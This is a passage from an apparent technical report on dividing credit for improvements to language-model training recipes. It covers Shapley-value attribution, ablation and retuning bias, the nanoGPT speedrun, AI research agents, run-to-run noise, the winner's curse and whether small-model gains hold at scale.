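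If contributions interact only in pairs, a better correction is to average each change's leave-one-out and add-one-in credits. Leave-one-out credit counts each pair's interaction in full and add-one-in credit ignores it, so the average gives each change in the pair half, as the Shapley value does. In the earlier example, B's credits of 2 and 4 average to its Shapley value of 3, and the credits for A and C also average to their Shapley values. For 20 changes, this takes 42 training runs instead of more than a million, provided every change can run alone.

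The shortcut can be checked, because it implies that the two totals lie equally far above and below the true gain, as 10 and 8 did around 9. For the four Transformer components, a leave-one-out total of 1.83 doublings and a true gain of 0.41 would imply an add-one-in total of about −1, meaning that adding each component separately would, on balance, have made the older recipe much worse. A true gain of 1.43 would imply an add-one-in total of about +1, which is more plausible for components that researchers adopted because they seemed to help. Adding each one separately to the Retro Transformer would show whether the smaller interaction is correct or whether interactions among three or four components also matter.

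### Retuning after a removal

A training recipe has many settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update). Researchers tune these settings to suit the rest of the recipe. If someone removes a component without retuning them, the remaining recipe performs worse than it could, and the ablation result includes that loss in the component's value.

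In the earlier example, removing the step-size rule A cut the gain from 9 to 5, for a credit of 4. Suppose the old rule works better with a smaller base step, and that retuning the step brings the gain back up to 7. The credit for A is then only 2. More generally, write v(S, h) for the gain with changes S and settings h. If N is the full set of changes and h* its best settings, then

v(N, h*) − v(N without i, h*) ≥ v(N, h*) − maxₕ v(N without i, h)

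because the best settings for the reduced recipe can't be worse than h*. Apart from noise, an ablation without retuning can therefore only overstate a change's value. The opposite happens when a researcher adds a new change to an old recipe. The settings suit the old recipe, so a test without retuning can only understate what the change could do. In both cases, the error favours whatever is already in the recipe.

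Gundlach and colleagues found that the settings used for the older method can change how large a gain appears. Standard practice for LSTMs included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On their data, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 at best with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. Keeping the recommended setting would have made the Transformer's advantage look larger. The value of the AdamW optimizer is similarly uncertain. They measured a gain of 1.67 over the simpler SGD, using settings from a study that found only a very small gap between the two when SGD is well tuned. They write that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the gaps they measured.

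How much retuning is right depends on what the credit is for. If the laboratory wants to know whether it can delete a component, it should retune as much as it would in practice. If it wants to know what the contribution caused, it has to consider what would have happened if nobody had proposed it. Researchers would have tuned the recipe without it for months, and might have found a substitute. No ablation reproduces all of that, but one with thorough retuning comes closer.

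Retuning requires many more training runs, though. Trying three learning rates triples the number, and trying every combination of three learning rates and three batch sizes multiplies it by nine. With all nine combinations, the 3,802 runs needed in the previous section's example for sampled Shapley values of 20 changes would become about 34,000.

### A public record of who improved what

Crediting changes in the order they were merged needs no extra runs. The longest public example is the nanoGPT speedrun, described in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Volunteers compete to train a model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The model started as a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2, and contestants may change almost anything except the data. Each record builds on the code of earlier ones, and a table lists each record's time, main changes and contributors.

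The record training time in the table fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes in early 2025. Wang (2026) reported in June 2026 that work by Recursive, which uses AI to do AI research, had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. How much credit each record earns depends heavily on whether the gain is measured in minutes saved or as a speedup factor. The second record, which tuned the learning rate and introduced rotary encoding, saved 13.6 minutes. The twelfth, which adopted a faster attention routine with a much longer context, saved 2.2 minutes. Both sped up training by a factor of 1.43, but measuring in minutes would give the second record about six times as much credit because it came when training took longer.

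The table also suggests that the order of improvements matters. In October 2024, Jordan and a co-author introduced an optimizer called Muon, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025), flukeskywalker later rearranged the speedrun's ingredients to compare optimizers on an up-to-date architecture. Training took 10 minutes 15 seconds with Adam, the usual optimizer, and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, a factor of 1.68. Muon seems to have become more valuable once the other improvements were in place.

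However, two later records also belong to Muon. One improved the optimizer itself (a factor of 1.12) and the other spread its extra work across the chips (1.16). Multiplied together, the three Muon records give 1.63, close to 1.68. Most of the apparent interaction may therefore come from dividing one contribution into three entries. The comparison is also confounded because the two scripts handle the model's output layer differently. flukeskywalker found it hard to remove these differences by tuning with the computing power available.

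Other entries combine several contributions. The fifth record cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes with four separate changes, and the table doesn't show how much each one saved. The twentieth has six contributors, who together saved nine seconds. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce these improvements. Each of its 19 tasks starts from the previous record's script, so the tasks keep the same order and the same combinations of changes.

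One of the most successful contestants tried to divide a later stretch more finely. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 improvements and estimates how many seconds each one saved. The estimates add up to 28 seconds, but a 20 per cent drop to 2 minutes 20 seconds is a saving of about 35 seconds. The list may be incomplete, and its author calls the estimates rough, but a laboratory would find the same kind of discrepancy in its own staff's accounts.

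One of the 16 improvements was the removal of a layer. A contestant ran ablations on the model's MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately), found that the first mattered least, and deleted it. He then trained for more steps to make up part of the lost quality, and the run still finished about 1.5 seconds sooner. By leave-one-out, the layer had a positive value when the number of steps was fixed, but a negative value when that number could change.

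### Twenty changes that seemed to add up

The best-known evidence that small gains add up comes from Karpathy's autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent edit a model's training code, run a short experiment and decide what to do next. In March 2026, he let it work for two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, they made a larger model about 11 per cent faster to train. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post that retells Karpathy's announcement, calls the improvements "additive".

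Karpathy's leaderboard entry is more restrained. He writes that all the improvements came from the autonomous research and "easily translated" from 12 layers to 24. The record fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The entry doesn't give the gain from any single change or describe a test of whether the gains add up.

The procedure also makes it hard to tell whether the changes interact. *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle* explains that the agent committed each change that improved the result and used the new code as the baseline for the next experiment. Each gain was therefore measured on top of the earlier changes, so the gains always add up to the total improvement on the model where the agent measured them, even if the changes interact. To detect interactions, someone would have to add each change separately to the original code, or remove each one from the final code.

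Even if the 20 changes are additive, this doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. The agent kept about one change in 35, and only if it helped on top of everything already accepted, so changes that clashed with earlier ones were rejected. The accepted changes also brought small gains, about 0.6 per cent each on the larger model if they contributed equally. Small adjustments to different settings tend to be closer to additive than replacements of whole components, because each adjustment barely alters the conditions in which the others operate.

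The 11 per cent also depends on the measure used. To claim a record, a model must beat GPT-2 on CORE, an average of 22 benchmarks. Karpathy's improved model scored 0.2690 over five runs, well above the required 0.2565, so he could have shortened the training further. He stopped because he also wanted to match the previous record's validation loss, which the model only narrowly beat (0.71808 against 0.71854). If he had used only the CORE score, the same 20 changes would have been worth more than 11 per cent.

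### Agents that test their own improvements again

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes in more detail how research agents handle interactions. The company ran 18 AI models several times each, for a total of 153 runs. Each run used eight H200 chips and lasted up to eight days. The task was a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The architecture of the model being trained and its data stay fixed, so most of the useful changes are to the optimizer and its settings. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the best human claim was 2,600.

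To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with fixed random seeds that it couldn't alter. A program then accepted the claim if the average loss was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28, to exclude lucky results. These were some of the best accepted results:

| AI model | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
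| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7.2% |

Prime Intellect found that almost all the models came up with similar ideas, none of them fundamentally new, but tested them differently. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or mistook their own bugs for evidence. Grok 4.5 lost a useful normalization method twice this way. The stronger models treated a negative result as applying only to the recipe they had tested. After every merge, they repeated their ablations on all the accepted changes and dropped any that no longer helped. When the recipe changed, they retested ideas that had failed before. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting called β₂ under a new recipe. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test pairs of changes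 that were harmful separately but useful together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps.

Prime Intellect is reporting on its own experiment, and one of the agent programs it tested is its own product. Kimi K3 needed 2,930 steps with that program and 2,974 with another. Two runs of the same model with the same program typically differed by 54 steps after a day, so the 44-step advantage could be luck. Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of at least three attempts, which makes every model look better than its average. The company based its claim that retesting was a key to success on reading the records of the runs. It did not test the claim by preventing half of the agents from retesting and comparing the results. It has published the records, so other researchers can check its reading.

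Retesting in this way is practical on small models. If an agent merges 20 changes and repeats every ablation after each merge, it needs 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 extra runs. At 83 chip-hours each, as in the small trial described earlier, they take about 17,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of one large trial. The laboratory then has up-to-date leave-one-out credits, but only for the small model and from single runs.

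The agents' findings would be hard to fit into any fixed record of credit. Suppose two changes each add 1 step when made alone but save 3 steps together. Add-one-in credit is −1 for each, so an agent rewarded that way would submit neither. Crediting by merge order gives the first change −1 and the second 4. Leave-one-out gives each change 4, a total of 8 for a joint gain of 3. The Shapley value gives each 1.5.

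Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalization method had made them useless. Suppose the mechanisms had saved 40 steps and the normalization saves 60 with or without them. Crediting by order of merging gives the mechanisms 40 steps and the normalization 20. Leave-one-out credit gives the mechanisms nothing and the normalization 20. Once Kimi K3 deletes the mechanisms, the normalization's leave-one-out credit rises to 60, even though the recipe needs as many steps as before.

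## How large must a gain be to stand out from run-to-run noise?

Every rule for dividing credit starts from measured gains, and a laboratory measures a gain by comparing training runs. Results vary with the random seed, so a change that seems to cut the loss by 0.0005 may have done nothing, or it may have cut the loss by twice that much. The smaller the gain is relative to this noise, the more runs the laboratory needs to tell the difference.

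### Five sources of noise

A measured result can change for at least five reasons while the recipe stays the same:

| Source | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The random starting values of the parameters | Using the same seed for both recipes |
| Data order | The order in which the model sees the training text | Using the same seed for both recipes |
| Hardware nondeterminism | The order in which parallel chips add numbers, which affects rounding | Repeating the run |
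| Choice of checkpoint | The score, which rises and falls between steps even late in training | Averaging the last few checkpoints |
| Finite test set | Which questions happen to be in the test | Using the same questions for both recipes, and more of them |

A shared seed helps because lucky starting values tend to help both recipes, so the luck cancels when a researcher subtracts one result from the other. Prime Intellect's study of research agents deliberately left the agents to discover this. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent noticed that repeating a recipe with the same seed still changed the loss slightly, because the chips are not deterministic. These changes were much smaller than seed noise, so an agent that knew about them could compare two recipes on one seed and detect differences that the usual test would miss with the same amount of compute. Several agents redesigned their experiments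 to do so.

Pairing runs by seed reduces noise more when the two recipes are similar. If each recipe's results have standard deviation s across seeds, and the two recipes' results have correlation ρ, the difference between paired runs has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). With unrelated seeds the variance is 2s², so a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of ten. A small adjustment to the optimizer probably leaves the correlation high. A shared seed cancels less of the noise when the change is a deeper model, which has more layers to initialize, or a new data mixture, which changes the training text. The gain may also differ from seed to seed, so researchers still need several pairs.

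Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra small models and found that the initial weights affected the results quite a lot, while the other randomness in training had little effect. If this is generally true, giving both recipes the same initial weights would remove most of the noise. Seven runs of one small recipe are weak evidence for that, though they fit what the agents found.

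### How many runs a gain needs

Say a laboratory trains each of two recipes n times with independent seeds and compares the average losses. The difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). At the usual 5 per cent level, the laboratory declares a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5 per cent of comparisons between equally good recipes. To detect a true gain g with 80 per cent probability (called 80 per cent power), g must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting g = 2.80 × s√(2/n) and solving for n gives

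n = 2 × 2.80² × (s/g)² ≈ 15.7 (s/g)²

runs for each recipe. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

The nanoGPT speedrun gives an estimate of s in a real task. Prime Intellect's eight-run test requires a margin of 0.00141, which leaves roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. If the noise is normally distributed, that margin is 3.09 standard errors, so the standard error of the eight-run average is about 0.00141 / 3.09 = 0.00046. The spread of single runs, s, is √8 times larger, or about 0.0013. This figure is inferred from the test's rule, and the true spread may be a little smaller because the noise estimate Prime Intellect gave its agents was slightly too large.

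| True gain in loss | Chance that the better recipe wins when each is run once | Runs per recipe for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 92% | 4 |
| 0.0013 | 76% | 16 |
| 0.0005 | 61% | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 52% | 2,650 |

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), which describes an earlier experiment on the same task, reports about 10,000 runs in 14,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 per run, including some runs that stopped early. At that rate, the 212 runs needed to confirm a gain of 0.0005 take about 300 chip-hours, or a day and a half on an eight-chip machine. A laboratory could do this for one promising change to a tiny model, but would be unlikely to do it for each of a thousand ideas. Testing that many would also require a stricter threshold, because the 5 per cent level would let through about 25 worthless changes as improvements. Prime Intellect used a one-in-a-thousand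 threshold, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

Researchers who run each recipe only once therefore often can't tell which is better. Kimi K3, for example, designed a mathematically cleaner version of a step in the optimizer and rejected it after one run ended at a loss of 3.28895, compared with 3.28684 for the standard version. With a spread of 0.0013 and unrelated seeds, two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The rejection was better justified if Kimi K3 used the same seed for both runs.

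The stronger agents saved runs by testing in stages. They repeated borderline results on three seeds and did all eight runs only when their own estimate of the noise justified it. In 62 of the roughly 100 agent runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of using the figure it was given, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. Measuring the noise may have helped, but better models may also just be more likely to do it.

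The standard of proof also affects how much credit a contribution gets. The public leaderboard had accepted the agents' starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's rule the recipe passed only at 3,290. That 40-step difference is larger than the 31 steps Fable 5 gained from its late retest.

### Testing many changes in the same runs

A laboratory can reduce the number of runs it needs by testing many changes at once. If each run includes each of 20 changes with probability one half, about 106 of 212 runs contain any given change. The same 212 runs can then measure all 20 changes about as precisely as they would have measured one, as long as every combination can run and interactions are small. Each measured gain is an average over recipes that contain about half of the other changes, unlike the recipe the laboratory will use. Including each change with probability 0.9 brings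 the tested recipes closer to the real one but takes about 590 runs for the same precision.

Seed noise also adds to the error in the sampled Shapley values described earlier. In that example, averaging over 200 random orders left an error of about 7 per cent of a typical credit. Each marginal gain is the difference between two runs, so its seed noise is √2 × 0.0013 = 0.0018. Averaging 200 of these gains reduces the noise to 0.00013, which is 26 per cent of a credit of 0.0005. Seed noise would therefore be a much larger source of error than the choice of orders, even after 3,802 training runs.

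### A successor that is trained once

None of these remedies is available at full size, where the laboratory trains each successor once. If the successor's seed noise were also 0.0013 and the laboratory retrained it without a contribution worth 0.0005, the model without the contribution would still have a 39 per cent chance of performing better. Reaching 80 per cent power would take 212 runs of eight weeks each, or about 33 years on the same cluster. Larger models may be less noisy, but a laboratory that trains only one cannot directly measure that model's seed noise.

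The successor's total improvement is much easier to detect. If 200 contributions each lower the loss by 0.0005 and the gains add up, the total is 0.1, nearly 80 times the noise.

### Which benchmarks can tell two recipes apart

Laboratories also care about benchmark scores, which are often noisier than validation loss. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this noise on 30 benchmarks. To separate its sources, they trained 20 models of a billion parameters, ten that differed only in initialization and ten that differed only in data order. They also scored checkpoints during training, and accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30. Choosing a different checkpoint could therefore change the score by more than many useful contributions would.

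The benchmarks that varied most between late checkpoints also varied most with initialization and data order (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Heineman and colleagues therefore measure noise by the variation between late checkpoints, which requires no extra training. A laboratory could measure this variation in its one successor run to see which benchmarks to distrust. But it couldn't use the result as an estimate of how much scores vary with initialization and data order, because two kinds of noise can be highly correlated without being equal in size.

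They then tested whether less noisy benchmarks lead to better decisions. Their measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairwise choices made on small models that turn out right on large ones:

decision accuracy = (pairs that the small and large models rank the same way) / (all pairs)

The study used 25 sets of training text, which form 300 pairs, and trained small models and a one-billion-parameter model on each set. A prediction counts as right if the small models rank the two sets in a pair in the same order as the large models do. Random guessing would be right half the time.

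Each benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio was its signal, the gap between the best and worst of the small models' scores, divided by its noise. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise was a good predictor alone. A very stable benchmark is still useless if every model scores about the same on it, and a noisy one can be useful if the models' scores differ widely.

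Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, for both small and large models, raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. Changing the scoring helped more. Most benchmarks count right answers, so small models that can't yet solve the problems all score near zero. Heineman and colleagues instead measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text. These are some of the results for models of 150 million parameters predicting the ranking at a billion:

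| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |

On mathematics, choosing by the usual score was no better than chance. However, the definition of decision accuracy applies the same measure to small and large models, so the 90 per cent is the accuracy of predicting which large model gives the right answers more probability. That model may not be the one that solves more problems. Whole sets of training text also probably differ more from each other than a recipe does before and after one contribution, so decision accuracy is likely to be lower for single contributions.

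### Three runs of one fine-tuning recipe

Results from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, can vary a lot from run to run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small differences between their training recipes. They built five more training datasets to fix an apparent weakness, but none of them worked. They then trained one recipe three times, changing only the random seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, so they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

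Papers usually report only the margin of error from the finite test set, which was 3.4 points here. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variance from training as roughly twice as large, comparing widths in points rather than statistical variances, which are squared. If 3.4 points is a 95 per cent margin, the standard deviation from the test set is 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds is 4.4 points, so the variance across seeds is more than six times as large. But the 4.4 figure comes from only three runs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

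The noise also wasn't bell-shaped. Two runs nearly agreed, but the third scored much lower, failing to put its answer in the requested form 41 per cent of the time. If one run in three does this, two single runs of the same recipe will differ by about eight points in four cases out of nine, and a researcher could easily mistake that gap for a major discovery.

They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per recipe at 90 per cent power, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. At 80 per cent power, the formula above gives 8 and 30. They could not do that many runs for either effect. One effect on accuracy did stand out from the noise, a difference of 6.9 points between two ways of training. It is smaller than the range across seeds, but it is based on 15 separately trained models instead of one comparison. Some other measures varied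 little between runs. The average length of the reasoning, for example, was between 132 and 152 words in all three runs, so a contribution meant to shorten the reasoning would have been much easier to credit than one meant to raise accuracy.

### The winner's curse

Noise makes the credits less precise and also inflates them. A laboratory keeps the changes that look best, and they look best partly because of luck, so the accepted changes will on average be worth less than their measured gains. This bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse, arises even if nobody tries to exploit the noise.

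How much to discount a gain depends on how much real gains vary. Suppose the true gains of all the changes a laboratory tries are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation t, and each measured gain has noise s. (Here s is the noise of the difference between recipes, which for two single runs is √2 times the seed noise.) Given a measured gain x, the expected true gain is

x × t² / (t² + s²)

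If t is half of s, the factor is 0.25 / 1.25, or one fifth, so a measured gain of 0.005 reflects a true gain of 0.001 on average. The factor is the same for every x, so a stricter acceptance threshold doesn't make the measured gains proportionally closer to the true ones. If the laboratory accepts the top 5 per cent of such changes, their true gains still add up to a fifth of their measured gains, and about 15 per cent of the accepted changes make the model worse.

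If an agent builds on each accepted change and keeps a lucky score as the baseline for the next experiment, it may reject real improvements until it runs the baseline again. It may also accept harmful changes without anyone noticing. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, removing components from one agent's recipe and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps, because some of the components were making the recipe worse. The agent could have accepted those components because of lucky runs, or they could have helped at first and become harmful when combined with later changes.

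Karpathy avoided part of this problem by measuring the combined effect of his 20 improvements again, on a larger model. The 11 per cent gain comes from that measurement, not from adding up 20 scores that luck may have inflated.

### How companies correct for it in product experiments

Internet companies have dealt with the winner's curse for years. They show a new feature to a random group of users, compare that group with everyone else, and launch the features that do well. The measured effects of the launched features add up to more than their real total. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, addressed this problem at Airbnb by estimating the bias so that the company can subtract it.

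The size of the bias follows from the normal curve. If a change has true gain a and noise s, and the laboratory accepts it when its measured gain is above c, the change adds on average

s × φ((c − a) / s)

too much to the total, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With a = 0 and c = 1.96s, this is 0.058s for every change tried. If agents tried a thousand worthless changes to the nanoGPT recipe, with two single runs for each, about 25 would pass. Their measured gains would add up to about 0.1, as much as the 200 real contributions in the earlier example. In practice, nobody knows a, so the correction has to use an estimate of it, which is least reliable where the noise is largest.

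The winner's curse also affects how a company divides resources between teams. According to *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, many companies allocate resources to product groups by the estimated impact of the features they launch. The standard estimates can overstate that impact and also distort the allocation, because noise inflates some groups' results more than others'. Suppose two research teams have equally good ideas, with t = 1, and keep every change with a positive measured gain. One team runs careful experiments, with s = 1, and the other runs careless ones, with s = 2. The careless team reports an average gain of 1.78 per accepted change but delivers 0.36, while the careful team reports 1.13 and delivers 0.56. A manager who trusts the reports will give more computing power to the careless team.

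Shrinking each estimate by t² / (t² + s²) solves this if t is right. *Overcoming the winner's curse* shows that the corrected total is then unbiased even after selection. The blog post *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, a response to Airbnb's work, recommends a multilevel model, which estimates t from all the experiments together. In the simplest version, t² is the variance of all the measured gains minus s². If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 0.0020 and the noise is 0.0018, t is about 0.0009 and the factor is 0.19. The calculation has to include the failures, so a laboratory that records only its successes can't do it. It can also mislead if most ideas do nothing and a few are excellent, because a bell curve fitted to all of them would shrink the estimates for the excellent ones too much.

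*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias from selecting winners persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited sample. It recommends selecting a winner on one part of the data and measuring its value on another. For training runs, this means choosing a change on one set of seeds and calculating its credit from new ones. With eight new runs for each recipe, the noise in a gain is 0.00065, still more than a true gain of 0.0005, but the errors now fall equally in both directions. If a laboratory retests 100 such contributions, each with its own eight baseline runs, it can estimate their summed gain to within about 13 per cent, even though most of the individual credits remain too uncertain to use.

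## Do gains found on small models hold in the full-size successor?

Fresh seeds take the luck out of a measured gain, but a laboratory that retests a contribution this way is still training small models. The gap between its result and the contribution's value in the successor has two parts:

measured small gain − true large gain = (measured small gain − true small gain) + (true small gain − true large gain)

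Repeating a small trial reduces the noise in the measured gain, but it can't reduce the error that comes from assuming the gain will be the same in a larger model. Suppose thousands of runs show that a step-size rule lowers the loss of a billion-parameter model by 0.0005. If the gain halves with every tenfold increase in training computation, it will be less than 0.00001 in the successor, which takes more than a million times as much computation. The gain could also grow with size, in which case the small trial would understate the rule's contribution.

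### Changes that shift the curve and changes that tilt it

For a given recipe, loss falls roughly as a power law when the training computation C grows:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. With logarithmic scales on both axes, L − E plots as a straight line with slope −α. A newsletter article from Epoch AI uses lines like these to explain two kinds of improvement. Some changes shift the line sideways and save the same proportion of computation at every size. Others change its slope, so the saving depends on the size of the run.

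If the old recipe has constants A₁ and α₁ and the new one has A₂ and α₂, setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain

f(C) = (A₁ / A₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

where C is the computation the old recipe uses. When the slopes are equal, the last factor is 1, and a measurement at one size is correct for all of them.

After their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues measured these slopes by training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They found α = 0.093 for the Transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs. The exponent of C is then 0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. The 7.9-fold advantage from the previous experiments, at a loss of 5.3, grows to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and extending the lines to the computation typical of 2017 gives about 77-fold. Even the 29-fold figure seems to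 involve some extrapolation, because by the fitted line an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ operations to reach a loss of 4.4, and the largest LSTM in the experiment took about 10¹⁷ by the usual rule of thumb.

Most of the other changes scaled similarly. The slope was 0.089 for the "Retro" Transformer, with its four older components, and it hardly differed between AdamW and SGD. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these gains as the same at every size, which is reasonable for models this small. But the final run in this report's running example takes about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the difference between the modern Transformer's slope of 0.093 and the Retro one's 0.089 were real and continued to that scale, the modern Transformer's advantage would be about three times as large there as at 10¹⁵ operations.

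A small trial would have missed the benefit of Chinchilla scaling almost completely. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model rather than on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow equally, the rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the gain from switching to the new rule is a factor of only 1.2 at the size of a billion-parameter trial, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, and well over 100 at 2 × 10²⁶ if the formula holds that far.

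Gains can also reverse. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper's finding that filtering training data helps when computation is scarce, but that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. Filter B in the earlier example could be like this. It would then earn credit in every trial a laboratory had the resources to run, yet make the successor worse.

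### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much more efficient training had become since 2012 by extending their lines to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the trend among notable models (not just the best) had reached by 2023. Their total was a 3,360-fold gain, mostly from the switch to Transformers (a factor of 352) and Chinchilla scaling (3.7).

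This total depends heavily on the slopes. When they made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Keeping the loss fixed is the fairer test, because changing the slope with A fixed also changes the losses they measured. The statistical error in each slope is at most 0.001, much less than 25 per cent of the difference between them. They expect larger errors from tuning, the data and the assumed value of E. Epoch AI objects to any extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, since a slope found in tiny models may not continue at larger scales.

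The choice of baseline causes a problem even if the slopes are exactly right. Take a series of Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last, that all use a mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the model). Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year. Measured against ordinary Transformers, it is always twice as high, so it doesn't grow at all. The models are the same in both cases. The first figure rises only because LSTMs fall further behind as training runs get larger, and nobody has to invent anything for that to happen. (Forethought doubts the constant factor of two, citing studies in which the benefit of mixtures of experts also grows with computation.)

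If a laboratory measured every successor against one old recipe, it would find progress each year that none of that year's contributors had made. Comparing the successor with its predecessor doesn't solve this, because the successor usually also gets more computation. The laboratory would need to train a model using the predecessor's recipe and the same amount of computation as the successor, which means a second full-size run.

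### Optimizers that help less as models grow

Muon made the nanoGPT speedrun up to 1.68 times as fast on a model of about 124 million parameters, and researchers have claimed twofold speed-ups for other new optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these optimizers against AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs.

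One study of optimizers first checked whether the AdamW baselines were weak. In one widely copied recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate doubled its training speed on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as many new optimizers had claimed. The study therefore tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. After this tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

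The best optimizers were 1.4 times as efficient as the baseline at 0.1 billion parameters, about 1.3 times at the next sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If a laboratory awarded a point for every doubling of efficiency, an optimizer would earn 0.49 points at the smallest size and 0.14 at the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower loss no longer improved benchmark scores, which averaged 66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though the study included no model that large.

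The ranking of optimizers also changed with the amount of training data. Muon led when models trained on up to four times the Chinchilla amount (about 20 tokens per parameter), but Soap and Kron, two other optimizers, overtook it at eight times. Rankings could also flip late in a single run, as the learning rate fell. A small trial that copies the successor's recipe but stops early can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong optimizer.

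*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) gives a different explanation for the shrinking speed-ups. Muon and similar optimizers need their settings adjusted as a model gets wider and deeper, and the paper argues that they keep their advantage when researchers adjust them by the right rules. It also cites an earlier result in which Muon stayed about twice as fast as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues extrapolated their settings to the largest model. They confirmed that the AdamW result was within 0.003 of the best they could find, but they don't report the same check for Muon.

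If this reply is right, the optimizer's value in the successor depends on a second contribution, the rule for adjusting the optimizer's settings. A small trial can't measure this dependence because the small model's settings are already tuned.

### Choosing training data with small models

Datasets are the best-tested case. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds per combination. This let them check how a different choice of dataset would have turned out, which a laboratory cannot do if it trains only its preferred recipe.

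Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten benchmarks. This ranking correctly predicted the better dataset at a billion parameters in about 80 per cent of pairs, using about 2 per cent of the larger model's computation. With 300 pairs, about 60 predictions would be wrong. Some of the errors are noise, since the scores of billion-parameter models trained on the same data could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points. But they also saw the trends for different datasets cross frequently as the models grew, and no ranking at a single size can predict a crossing.

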